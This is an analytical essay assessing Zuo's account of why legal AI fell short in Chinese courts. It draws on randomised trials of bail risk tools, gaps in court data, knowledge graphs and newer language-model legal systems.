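The best defence of Zuo is that this kind of research leads to useful tools. Amaranto and colleagues borrowed their method from Kleinberg's bail study and suggested that prosecutors might one day see the model's scores while deciding whether to charge. American researchers also tested tools already in use. State agencies published studies of COMPAS, journalists reanalysed its scores, and a defendant argued about its weaknesses before his state's highest court. Zuo cites no comparable public test of the 206 system. Courts can improve their tools more easily when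 they know where those tools fail, so Zuo's admiration for the United States seems justified on this point.

Still, this is a reason to expect good results later, whereas Zuo claimed that Americans already had them. Research on past cases is also not the only way to build a useful tool, since Shenzhen's courts built theirs on large language models.

### When judges see the scores

Later researchers have studied how real judges respond to a risk score, which Zuo's examples left out. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of the research on risk tools, distinguishes whether software predicts better than a judge from whether a judge decides better with software. Most of Zuo's research examples address only the first question. On the second, the review concludes that such aids have so far had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions, and it finds large gaps in what is known about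 how judges respond to the advice.

The strongest test took place in Dane County, Wisconsin, where researchers ran a randomised trial of a tool called the Public Safety Assessment. At an arrested person's first hearing, the judge must choose between release on a signature and cash bail. The tool rates the risk of missing court and the risk of committing a new crime on six-level scales, and flags the risk of a violent crime with a yes or no. The judge received these results only in cases chosen at random.

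*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) reported from preliminary data that the scores had little overall effect on the judge's decisions. They appeared to make the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards men rated as risky. The tool's recommendations also seemed harsher than necessary unless a county considered missed hearings and new crimes very harmful.

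A later analysis of the trial, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), found that the recommendations did not make decisions about cash bail more accurate. Following the tool alone would generally have produced worse decisions than the judge made with or without it. Kleinberg's simulation suggested roughly the opposite. The two results are compatible, because the Public Safety Assessment, which courts were using, is much simpler than Kleinberg's model, and one county can't represent the whole country.

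Albright (2024) found a larger effect in Kentucky, where bail judges received an algorithm's recommendation in some cases but not in others. In borderline cases, a recommendation to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 50%. This doesn't necessarily contradict the Wisconsin trial, because a large effect confined to borderline cases may not change the overall pattern much.

Judges in both countries may follow a tool for reasons that have little to do with its accuracy. In slides on the study, Albright compares defendants with the same algorithmic risk, which helps to separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the score. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation protects a judge's reputation, because if a released defendant is later arrested for a violent crime, the judge can point out that the algorithm advised release. The Chinese software that reported unusual judgments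 to a division head also changed the consequences a judge faced for disagreeing with a machine.

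## Why results fell short and what Zuo proposed

Zuo gives four reasons why legal AI did worse in Chinese courts than abroad. China started late and had few skilled people, its legal scholars didn't use statistics, its court data had serious defects, and its developers relied on general-purpose technology. All four concern what went into the tools. Zuo also mentions, without listing it as a cause, that planners knew little about what front-line court staff needed. That may explain more than any of the four reasons.

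### A late start

Zuo writes that Western researchers had studied legal AI for decades, and that those in the United States had an association devoted to it. In China, nearly all the officials and academics involved discovered the subject after AlphaGo's victories at Go. Skilled people were also scarce, because the best AI engineers preferred internet companies or finance. He thought most of the few who chose legal AI had no better option or were waiting for one, though he cites no evidence for this.

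Chinese interest in legal AI is older than Zuo suggests. Li Ting's 2023 article on AI and judicial fairness, *人工智能时代的司法公正*, traces research on AI and legal reasoning to an American paper of 1970 and the first Chinese proposal for computerised legal work to 1983. Li Keqiang, who later became premier and whose 2017 work report Zuo quotes, wrote that proposal with one co-author. Yang Yanchao cites Chinese books from 2000 and 2001 that discussed "robot judges". These few early writings don't show that China had a research community, so Zuo's point about people and money stands.

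Starting late can also be useful. Zuo concedes that China carried no "historical baggage", and Ji credits its judicial system with "some latecomer advantage". If the late start held Chinese courts back in 2019, it didn't do so for long. Liebman (2024) said in *Artificial Intelligence and Justice*, a lecture at Peking University that March, that American courts were adopting AI more slowly than China's because they worried about due process.

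### Scholarship without statistics

Zuo describes most Chinese legal scholarship as abstract and speculative, and complains that the few articles with statistics mostly only describe their data. A descriptive study might report that thieves get longer sentences in one province than in another. Zuo wanted analyses such as regression, which would estimate how much of that difference remains between thieves who stole similar amounts and had similar records. He had attended a European conference on empirical legal research that began with a full day of statistics training, for old professors as well as newcomers. Leading Chinese law journals, he writes, still found statistical research of this kind hard to accept.

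Zuo concludes that legal AI largely can't succeed without a revolution in legal scholarship. This is the weakest of his four explanations. Companies built COMPAS, LawGeex and ROSS without waiting for law professors to learn regression, and Shenzhen's courts later did the same, working with an AI company and their own judges. Zuo does empirical legal research himself, so he was also recommending more work in his own specialty.

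Statistics are more useful for testing whether a tool works. Before a court installs a similar-case system, someone can run searches for a sample of recent cases and count how many results a judge would find relevant. The judges in City C apparently had to discover for themselves that their system drew on only a few provinces.

### Court data

Zuo's argument about data is his most detailed and most confusing, because he thinks China had more data than the West. China Judgments Online had become the world's largest public collection of judgments, with over 1.75 billion visits from abroad. Courts were also scanning decades of paper judgments. One research team told him that software could recognise the scanned content with more than 80% accuracy. He presents this as progress, though almost a fifth of the content could still be wrong.

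Zuo underestimates how much of the court record is available in the West. He writes that European courts generally don't put their judgments online, but the European Union's Court of Justice and the European Court of Human Rights both do. He notes that in the United States, plea bargains settle at least 90% of felony cases and juries don't explain their verdicts. He also singles out the US Supreme Court as able to record its hearings in full, but other American courts make transcripts too, though these can be expensive. Liebman mentioned a price of $7 a page in New York.

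The American bail and prosecution studies suggest that American tools did better because their data suited the task. A shortage of data can't explain the difference if China had more of it. The American researchers needed to know what happened to each defendant, so they could use records of charges, releases and later arrests without a judge's written reasons. Zuo similarly argues that contracts suit AI because companies produce them in huge numbers and usually start from a template.

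He then names three defects in the Chinese data, starting with uneven publication. Courts posted most judgments in some kinds of case, such as drunk driving, but too few in others, especially crimes by officials and lawsuits against the government. He warns that a model built on the website could be systematically wrong. An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose that courts decide 1,000 similar cases and post prison sentences more often than suspended ones:

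| Sentence | Cases decided | Share posted | Judgments online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prison | 600 (60%) | 80% | 480 (75%) |
| Suspended | 400 (40%) | 40% | 160 (25%) |

A model trained on the website's judgments would estimate that 75% of these offenders go to prison, when the true figure is 60%. Ten times as many cases would produce the same error, because the chance that a court posts a judgment depends on the result. If courts posted 64% of both kinds of judgment, the website would hold just as many, and the model's estimate would be correct.

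Uneven publication is a serious obstacle for academics and private companies, but courts can correct for it more easily. They know how many cases they decided, so they could count each published prison sentence as 1.25 cases and each published suspended sentence as 2.5. They could also train their software on the unpublished judgments. Uneven publication is therefore a poor excuse for the shortcomings of a system that a court commissioned.

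Zuo also complains that judgments contain little of the information that decides a case. The more revealing records may be those of discussions among the judges on the panel and in the court's adjudication committee, which considers difficult cases, and the reports that judges write afterwards. The public sees none of these records, but courts hold them and could train their own software on them. The courts would then have to make sure that the software didn't disclose the contents.

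The last defect is harder to fix. Zuo suspects that political and social considerations sometimes influence a decision without appearing in the judgment. Opening more files won't help if nobody wrote those considerations down. A tool that only predicts sentences might still do well if such considerations are rare or tend to accompany facts that the judgment does record, but one that explains decisions would learn to repeat the official explanation.

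Despite these defects, Zuo praises Chinese courts for a more open and mature attitude to data than their Western counterparts. The courts' online collection of judgments kept growing for a while. Li Ting cites the Supreme People's Court's 2021 report of 120 million judgments online, but adds that the website still held far fewer than the courts had produced. By 2023, however, courts were posting far fewer new judgments a year than when Zuo wrote, which makes his praise harder to justify today. The decline also makes his warning about gaps more important, since training data taken from the website now includes a smaller share of recent decisions.

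### Technology not built for law

According to Zuo, most products on the Chinese market used general-purpose technology, and attempts to build technology specifically for law had stalled. His example is the knowledge graph, a database of concepts and the links between them, such as an offence, its elements and the evidence each needs. Developers still planned and built these graphs by hand, and attempts to have software assemble them from legal texts had made no real progress.

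Qiu, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *专家知识数据化与文科智能*, show how much work this takes. They turned China's Personal Information Protection Law into a graph. They first chose the kinds of item it would contain, such as articles, the conditions under which a rule applies, and the actions it governs. They also defined the links between these items. Article 28, for example, allows an organisation to handle sensitive personal information only if it has a specific purpose and sufficient need, and takes strict protective measures. The graph would store these requirements as conditions, link them to the action they permit, and link both to Article 28.

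Legal experts then write a dictionary that matches different wordings to one concept, so that "a natural person's personal information" and "personal information" count as the same. The team also listed eight common sentence patterns, such as conditionals, that show how concepts relate. With these aids, trained assistants or ordinary software can mark up much of the text.

The rest needs a lawyer. Article 32 defers to other laws and regulations that require a licence for handling sensitive information but doesn't name them, so an assistant can only flag the passage for an expert, who has to find them. Experts may also disagree about how a rule is structured, and some of what they know is unwritten. This probably explains why automatic construction had stalled by 2018. Software could detect that two terms often appeared together, but that doesn't show whether one is a condition for the other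 or an exception to it.

Large language models have since taken over part of this work. In *Leverage Knowledge Graph and Large Language Model for Law Article Recommendation* (2024), the researchers still designed the outline of the graph, but a language model helped connect the articles of the Criminal Law with decided cases. Their method raised the accuracy of recommending the right article from 54.9% to 69.4% on cases from China Judgments Online. Zhang Haiguang's *JurisGraph Insight Engine 1.0v* (2025) combined a language model with a graph of 483 offences to answer legal questions.

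The distinction between general and legal technology has also become less clear. Wu (2025), a law professor at Zhejiang University, said in a talk that researchers used to build a separate model for each task, such as predicting a judgment or writing the court's reasoning. Newer systems such as Zhihai-Luwen are language models trained further on legal material and worked examples, and they look up relevant documents before answering. Some legal bodies simply use a general model. Global Times' *DeepSeek empowers judicial administration system* (2025) reported that prosecutors were using DeepSeek's models to find laws and suggest ranges for sentences and fines, although such announcements don't show how good the suggestions were.

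Language models still had weaknesses in 2025. Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2025) found that models summarising Chinese judgments could lose the structure of a case and connect facts wrongly, and proposed a method to correct this. Shen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *A Law Reasoning Benchmark for LLM with Tree-Organized Structures*, built a test of whether models can reason from the evidence to the facts a court must establish, a skill they considered unexplored. The 206 system had struggled with the same task in 2017. Models have improved greatly since these studies, and Shenzhen's judges already use one in most stages of a case. Building the graph by hand, the obstacle Zuo chose as his example, now matters much less because a language model can do useful legal work without a graph.

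### A remedy for law schools

Zuo's remedy takes up only a few lines at the end of the essay. He wants to change the "genes" of law schools by bringing in statisticians and computer scientists, and wants students to take courses in legal data and legal AI. He says he had already begun trying this. He also asks readers to accept that some uses of legal AI will never succeed, but doesn't say which.

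Zuo's university later offered some teaching of this kind. In November 2023 Zhang Ni, a research librarian at Sichuan University, gave a class for humanities students on building AI prediction models, including models of how judges use their discretion. The library, not the law school, ran the class. In September 2024 a Sichuan legal AI association was still calling for law to combine with computer science and other fields, according to *Data Governance, Artificial Intelligence Security Regulation and Legal Protection* (2025), a summary of its annual meeting.

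Better-trained graduates would help, but training them takes years and wouldn't change how courts choose their software. Hu Ling, a Peking University law professor who commented on Liebman's lecture, said that court managers have many cases and few judges, and that they assess courts by figures such as the share of cases closed each year. Higher and lower courts therefore need to process data quickly, which helps explain why large companies supply them with powerful digital systems. Hu thought tools that help judges with their cases were relatively peripheral to how courts run.

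A system can thus satisfy the managers who order it but be of little use to judges. This explains the failures in City C and Jiangsu at least as well as a shortage of statisticians does, and it calls for different remedies. A court could refuse to pay for a similar-case system until it covers judgments from the court's own province. It could let the judges who will use a product help choose it. It could also give judges the product's results only in cases chosen at random, as researchers did with the risk tool in Wisconsin, and compare the outcomes with those in other cases. Liu and Li ran an experiment with real judges, so such trials are feasible. Zuo proposes none of this, which is odd because he is an empirical researcher and his main complaint was that the tools didn't work.

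### Liu Yanhong's alternative

Liu Yanhong, then a law professor at Southeast University in Nanjing, disliked the same boom in scholarship but proposed the opposite response. She wanted scholars to return to legal doctrine, the systematic interpretation of existing law. She thought AI hadn't challenged any of the basic principles of law, and that lawyers only had to work out how to apply them to new situations.

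She criticized scholars who discussed thefts from cash machines as crimes of the AI age, although China had had cash machines since 1987. Others treated the death of a worker at a Volkswagen plant in 2015 as a killing by a robot, although the machine had only carried out an automatic routine. She also mocked proposals to punish robots by deleting their data, since repair shops routinely delete data from devices. She thought that adopting tools such as speech transcription and online search in courts differed little from clerks' earlier move from handwriting to typing.

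Liu is persuasive about the law of AI, since scholars don't need to understand machine learning to see that a robot can't suffer a punishment. But Zuo was concerned with whether search tools return the right cases and whether models' training data are biased, and scholars can't answer those questions through doctrine. Liu also worried about bias in court software, and thought courts were adopting the software before anyone had properly discussed why they needed it. A return to doctrine wouldn't equip scholars to investigate either problem.

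Zuo's project also needs people with Liu's skills. Qiu and colleagues chose doctrinal knowledge for their graph because scholars had already organised it article by article in commentaries on the law. Statisticians could not have written the dictionary or decided which rule prevails when two conflict. *Is There Still Room for the Application of Legal Methodology* (Lei, 2025) addresses a newer worry that language models seem to leave no room for legal method in judging. A judge who must check a model's draft still needs to know how to interpret a statute, so the spread of these models is also a reason to keep teaching doctrine.

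### Zuo's later articles

Zuo developed the last of his four causes in a 2020 article, whose title, *从通用化走向专门化*, calls for court AI to move from general-purpose to specialised technology. In 2021 he asked whether the age of the AI judge would come. According to Li Ting's summary, he answered that Chinese court AI was still in a "weak form" compared with its foreign counterparts. Courts didn't use it for the important parts of a decision, and it played no substantial role in sentencing.

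He now blamed the way developers built the software, which relied on knowledge graphs and made little use of statistics. As a result, it reflected what the law prescribes rather than what judges do. Suppose, in another invented example, that the law allows three to ten years for an offence, but judges nearly always give three or four. Software built on legal rules would suggest the whole range, not the three or four years that software built on past sentences would suggest. Zuo thought the rule-based approach could produce only a "trained" AI judge, without the practical reason of a real one.

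This continues the 2019 argument for empirical methods, but it is hard to reconcile with his warnings about data. To learn what judges do, software needs a fair sample of their decisions and some record of their reasons, and he had argued that the public judgments provide neither. The claim was also too broad, since the 206 system already had a sentencing model trained on past cases, though it isn't clear how much it influenced judges.

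Past practice isn't always a good guide either, as Ji had warned. Yu Chengfeng (2024), in *法律人工智能新范式*, treats rules and data as two traditions in AI, each with its own view of law, and argues that legal AI should combine them. In sentencing, for example, the law could set the limits, and past cases could show where sentences for similar offenders usually fall within them.
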